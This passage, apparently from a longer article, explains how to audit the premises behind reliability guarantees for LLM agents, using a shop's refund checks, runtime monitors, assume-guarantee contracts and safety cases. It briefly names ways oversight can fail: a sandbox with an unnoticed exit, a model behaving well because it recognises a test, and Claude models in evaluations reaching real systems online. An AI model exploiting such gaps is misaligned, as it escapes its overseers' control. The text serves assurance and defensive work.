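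A table of passes and failures does not show whether the agents ran together as a complete system or separately on the same missions. The software of Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore uses the weaker bound, which is valid in both cases, unless an engineer states that the complete system ran. Forgetting to state this makes the bound needlessly low, while stating it wrongly makes the bound invalid, and the mistake cannot be detected from the table.

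Other premises, such as those about the language model's version, the mix of requests and the payment service's behaviour, can become false after the test, so a monitor has to keep checking them. ModelPlex derives such a monitor from the proof. Krentsel and colleagues call a monitor "an executable representation of an assumption that must remain valid", and note that it can raise an alarm before the system visibly fails. They also warn that a monitor may have the same omissions as the documents engineers wrote it from, so operators should add measurements from an independent source.

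Finally, nobody can check in advance a premise about what an attacker will think of next year, or about which products the shop's customers will want to return. The auditor can calculate the damage if such a premise fails and ask a named person to accept that risk. Often the shop can also replace the premise. For example, instead of assuming that customers won't send new kinds of requests, the shop can program its software to pass every unfamiliar request to a person.

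### An audit of two checks

Suppose the shop adds two checks before each refund. A program compares the refund with the order records, and a second language model reviews the conversation with the customer. To test the checks, engineers prepare faulty refunds, such as refunds for the wrong amount or for goods that nobody returned. The first check misses 2% of them and the second misses 5%. The engineers claim that only 0.1% of faulty refunds will get past both, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

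This probability applies only to faulty refunds. If 3% of refunds are faulty, the claim implies that 0.003% of all refunds are faulty and get through. The table shows what happens to the 0.1% when one premise fails and the others hold.

| Premise | How to deal with it | Faulty refunds that get past both checks if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through both checks before payment | Enforce it by design | 1.1%, if 1% of faulty refunds bypass them |
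| The checks miss exactly 2% and 5% | Test it on data | Up to 0.27%, if each rate comes from 500 tests |
| The checks miss faults independently | Test it on data | Up to 2% |
| All deployed refunds are of the kinds tested | Watch it at runtime | Up to 1.1%, if 1% of faulty refunds are of another kind |
| Nobody designs refunds to pass both checks | Nobody can check it in advance | Up to 100% of the refunds so designed |

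The 0.27% figure allows for sampling error. If the first check missed 10 faults in 500 tests and the second missed 25, their true miss rates could be as high as 3.7% and 7.3%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. Multiplying these limits gives 0.27%.

The independence assumption makes a much larger difference. In the worst case, the second check misses every fault that the first one misses, so 2% of faults get past both instead of 0.1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the misses raises the rate to 0.4%, by the formula for two models that accept the same false claim.

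The shop can avoid relying on the premise by running both checks on the same faulty refunds and counting how often both miss. To support a joint miss rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, it needs 2,995 such tests without a joint miss. But if the true rate is exactly 0.1%, as the engineers calculated, about three of those tests will be joint misses, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. The shop will probably see none only if the true rate is much lower, such as 0.01%, where the chance is 74%. If 10,000 tests produce 10 joint misses, the shop can still claim a rate of at most 0.17% at the same confidence.

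Suppose the shop does get its 2,995 clean tests, but 1% of the faulty refunds in deployment are of a kind that nobody tested, such as refunds for gift cards. The tests put no limit on how often the checks miss these, so the auditor has to assume that all of them get through:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%.

Refunds of untested kinds now account for more than nine-tenths of the bound. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total only to 1.01%. Paying only refunds of tested kinds automatically and sending the rest to a person would help more. If nine in ten of the faulty refunds of untested kinds go to a person as a result, the total falls to 0.2%, not counting the person's mistakes.

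| Evidence about the two checks | Bound for the tested kinds | Bound if 1% are of an untested kind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates, with independence assumed | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Separate miss rates, with nothing assumed about dependence | 2% | 3.0% |
| 2,995 joint tests without a joint miss | 0.1% | 1.1% |

So independence is the most important premise before the joint tests, and the mix of refunds is the most important afterwards. The 1% figure also needs evidence. The shop can count untested kinds among all its refunds, but it doesn't know which deployed refunds are faulty. If 1% of all refunds are of untested kinds and faults are five times as common among them, these kinds make up about 5% of the faulty refunds, and the bound is also about 5%.

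No percentage usefully describes the premise about deliberate attacks, because a customer who discovers a false claim that passes both checks can repeat it and tell others. The gate that stops the agent at €5,000 a day limits the damage even when the checks fail.

### Events that end a guarantee

In the format of Bhardwaj and colleagues, with one line added, the result of the audit is:

- **Bound:** At most 1.1% of faulty refunds pass both checks. The part of this that comes from the tests has 95% confidence.
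- **Assumptions:** The test refunds were i.i.d. and their faults resemble real ones. No refund bypasses the checks. At most 1% of faulty refunds are of an untested kind. Nobody designs refunds to pass both checks.
- **Scope:** The tested kinds of refunds in their tested proportions, the current versions of both checks, and the current route to the payment service, with an allowance of 1% for other kinds.
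- **Ends when:** The shop changes a check, its language model, the refund policy or the route to payment, or the monitor finds too many unfamiliar refunds.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend a similar record, which they call a versioned assurance argument. It links a claim to its evidence, assumptions and scope, the people responsible, and the conditions that invalidate the claim. The list of events has to include changes outside the shop's own software. One of their examples is a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a graphics driver update leaves it with too little memory.

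An expiry rule is especially important for certificates that monitors issue during operation. Once such a certificate is issued, the theorem behind it gives no reason to withdraw it. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed this in their software by feeding a certified system 340 failures in a row, and it stayed certified. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate rejects only the claim that the chance of success was at or below the limit on every mission. It is evidence that the system was good enough at some point. Checking whether it is good enough today requires a second monitor that looks for deterioration.

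When one premise fails, a weaker guarantee may still hold. If the vendor replaces the language model in the second check, the joint tests no longer apply. The unchanged first check still misses 2% of faults of the tested kinds, so at most 2% of those faults can get past both checks. With 1% of untested refunds, the bound rises from 1.1% to 3.0%, and the shop can decide whether to accept the higher bound until it has repeated the joint tests.

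### Contracts that state the premise beside the promise

Engineers who build large systems from separate parts often use assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behaviour. The component fulfils the contract if, in every possible run, the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. Anyone who uses the component can see from the assumption what they have to provide.

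Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such contracts for tool-using agents and turn them into monitors. In an example like theirs, the assumption is that a policy service supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than this limit. After each event, the monitor gives the contract one of three values:

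- **FAIL:** The agent has broken its guarantee beyond repair while its assumption could still hold, for example by requesting €95 when the limit is €80.
- **IDLE:** The assumption has failed beyond repair, for example because the service supplied no valid limit. The monitor marks the environment as invalid and does not count a violation against the agent.
- **ACTIVE:** Neither has happened so far. The agent may still have duties to complete, such as notifying the customer, and if it has not done so by the end of the session, the final value is FAIL.

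During operation, the monitor blocks the event in the first two cases. IDLE means that the guarantee no longer applies and the agent may still be unsafe, so a report that counted IDLE runs as successes would be misleading. The separate values also help identify what to repair, since retraining the agent won't fix a broken policy service.

The definition can mislead an auditor who applies the monitor to old logs. If an assumption fails at any time during a run, the contract's final value is IDLE, even if the agent had already broken its guarantee. For example, if the agent exceeds its limit at step 3 and the policy service breaks down at step 10, the final value reflects only the policy service's failure. The live monitor would have blocked the agent at step 3, but an auditor of unmonitored runs has to check which failure came first.

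A contract that a monitor checks can cover only what the monitor observes in tool calls, results, messages and counters. The monitor can check that a limit arrived in the right format and from the right service, but not that the service chose the right limit. It also can't check that two reviewers err independently, because that depends on how their errors are related across many runs.

Contracts can also form a chain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules. The second checks whether the surroundings meet the conditions in the robot's certificate, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements.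 Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so if the surroundings don't meet the certified conditions, every later guarantee no longer holds, even if the robot can move well.

Suppose each of the three layers keeps its guarantee with probability 99% when the previous layer has kept its own. The probability that all three keep their guarantees is then 0.99³, or about 97.03%. Someone who knows only that each layer fails at most 1% of the time can still claim at least 97%, however the failures coincide. Dependence hardly matters in a chain of reliable layers, although it changed the bound for the two refund checks by a factor of 20. Here, the auditor should concentrate on the 99% figures. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate these figures from records that are not i.i.d. and how to keep them valid as conditions change.

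### Assurance cases and the search for defeaters

An assurance case connects many such pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. People usually call it a safety case if its main claim is about safety. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. A theorem can support one step, and each of the theorem's premises then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

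A case can easily convince the people who wrote it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, so want authors and reviewers to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. "The phone may receive the third message twice" would have been a defeater for the argument that WPA2 was secure.

A defeater for the shop's 2,995 clean tests might be that the same language model invented the faults and carries out the second check, so it may find its own faults unusually easy to recognise. The engineers could answer this by testing the check on faults that people have written. If the result is bad, they have to change the check or weaken the claim. If they can't run the test, they should record the doubt next to the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search to continue until nobody expects new information to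 change the decision. This standard is demanding, and deciding whether a case has met it takes judgement.

Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that safety cases are hard to apply as rigorously to AI as in older industries, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

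On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, sandboxes contain the models. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, safeguards are meant to protect against misuse and misalignment. These measures rest on different kinds of premise. Containment is a premise to enforce by design, while alignment tests provide data and monitoring is used to check for changes during use.

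A safety case that relies on a sandbox, a behavioural test and a monitor has an obvious weakness in each. The sandbox might have an unnoticed way out, the model might behave well only because it has recognised the test, and the monitor might raise the alarm after the harm is done. A good safety case would address these weaknesses with evidence, but it would protect people only if a weak case could delay a model's release.

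### Can an audit show that nothing is missing?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, for a system in an open, changing world, engineers generally cannot establish that their model includes everything important. That claim is partly about what lies outside the model, so reasoning within the model cannot establish it. If engineers add what they think is missing, they face the same question about the larger model. They can also test the system in the real world, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet. Even a model that is good enough now may stop being adequate if suppliers, customers or attackers change their behaviour.

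A proof can be complete when the claim has fixed boundaries. For example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and an engineer can prove that it gives the right answer for all of them. But this proof covers only the circuit's logic. Proving that the chip is fast enough, or that it still works when it gets hot, requires a larger model that includes the physical chip.

Premises enforced by design are a good test of the argument, because engineers change the system to fit the model rather than the model to fit the system. The €100 gate removes the part of the model gap that concerns the agent, but the guarantee still depends on the premise that every payment goes through the gate.

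The premise that the environment is isolated can fail as well. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review by Anthropic of 141,006 evaluation runs. In three of them, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured partner environment and accessed the systems of real organisations, although they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Someone had assumed the environment was isolated without checking. Krentsel and colleagues propose listing isolation as an assumption and testing it before the evaluation starts.

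Their argument still holds, so nobody can certify for all time that a gate has no way round it. But looking for ways round a gate is much easier than predicting every request a language model might make, because an engineer can list the programs that hold the password for the payment service and check the list again after every change. The shop can also ask the payment provider to refuse refunds above €100 on its account. Bypassing the gate would then not get the agent a larger refund, because every refund goes through the provider. The shop now depends on the provider's limit, which it can test by requesting a refund of €101.

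By contrast, the shop can't program two language models to make independent errors. It has to measure whether their errors are independent, and a new model version makes the measurement obsolete. If the shop can choose between a premise it can enforce and one it has to estimate, it should usually choose the one it can enforce, as long as the enforced rule prevents the harm that matters.

### Who should do the audit

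The people who wrote a proof know its premises best, but they are likely to overlook the same things again. Adding reviewers helps little if they all read the same documents. As Krentsel and colleagues point out, such reviewers, whether people or AI agents, compare the system with the same description of the world and add no evidence that the description is right. A mathematician can check only the derivation, so the shop also needs someone who knows the payment service, someone who has handled unusual refunds, and a manager with the authority to decide which losses are acceptable.

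Outsiders have less reason to protect the result, but they need access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace and rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The publication rules matter most to everyone else, who can't assess findings that stay inside the company.

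An auditor can do some of the work with logs alone. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks logs against rules about the order of events, such as "a valid invoice must eventually be paid". A language model labels the events, and a formal procedure then determines whether they obey the rule. Even small models used this way matched or outperformed frontier models that judged the logs on their own. Language models judge such rules less accurately as the distance between the events grows, and a payment may come months after the invoice. The method still depends on correct labels, so an auditor should check a sample of them by hand.

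Alamdari and colleagues also cite surveys that found AI audits inconsistent. Auditors lacked widely adopted standards and had limited access to models and data, and people harmed by a system seldom took part. Without clear standards and enforcement, a legal duty to audit may lead only to superficial compliance.

Each entry in the audit should name an observation that would show the premise to be false, the date when someone last looked for it, and the bound that applies if it is found. For example, "errors are independent: yes" would become "no joint miss in 2,995 tests in May; if the language model changes, the bound is 3.0%". Without these details, the audit could easily become another form to fill in, because an engineer can write "yes" in a few seconds and a manager can sign the page without knowing what it means.

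The entries should also show how good the evidence is. Dantas and Nowroozi graded the evidence for nine main claims in research on safe agents and gave seven the lowest grade, because each depended on one or two studies in narrow fields. A company that graded its own premises this way would probably find some weak ones, so an audit that rates every premise as well supported deserves suspicion.

The shop can also test its auditors. Krentsel and colleagues propose benchmarks with hidden omissions in the requirements, changes in the environment and faults in the evaluator that a team has to find for itself. The shop could hide a similar fault in a test copy of its system, for example by making the second check approve a refund whenever it times out. If the auditors still sign the certificate, they have been relying on the form without checking the system.
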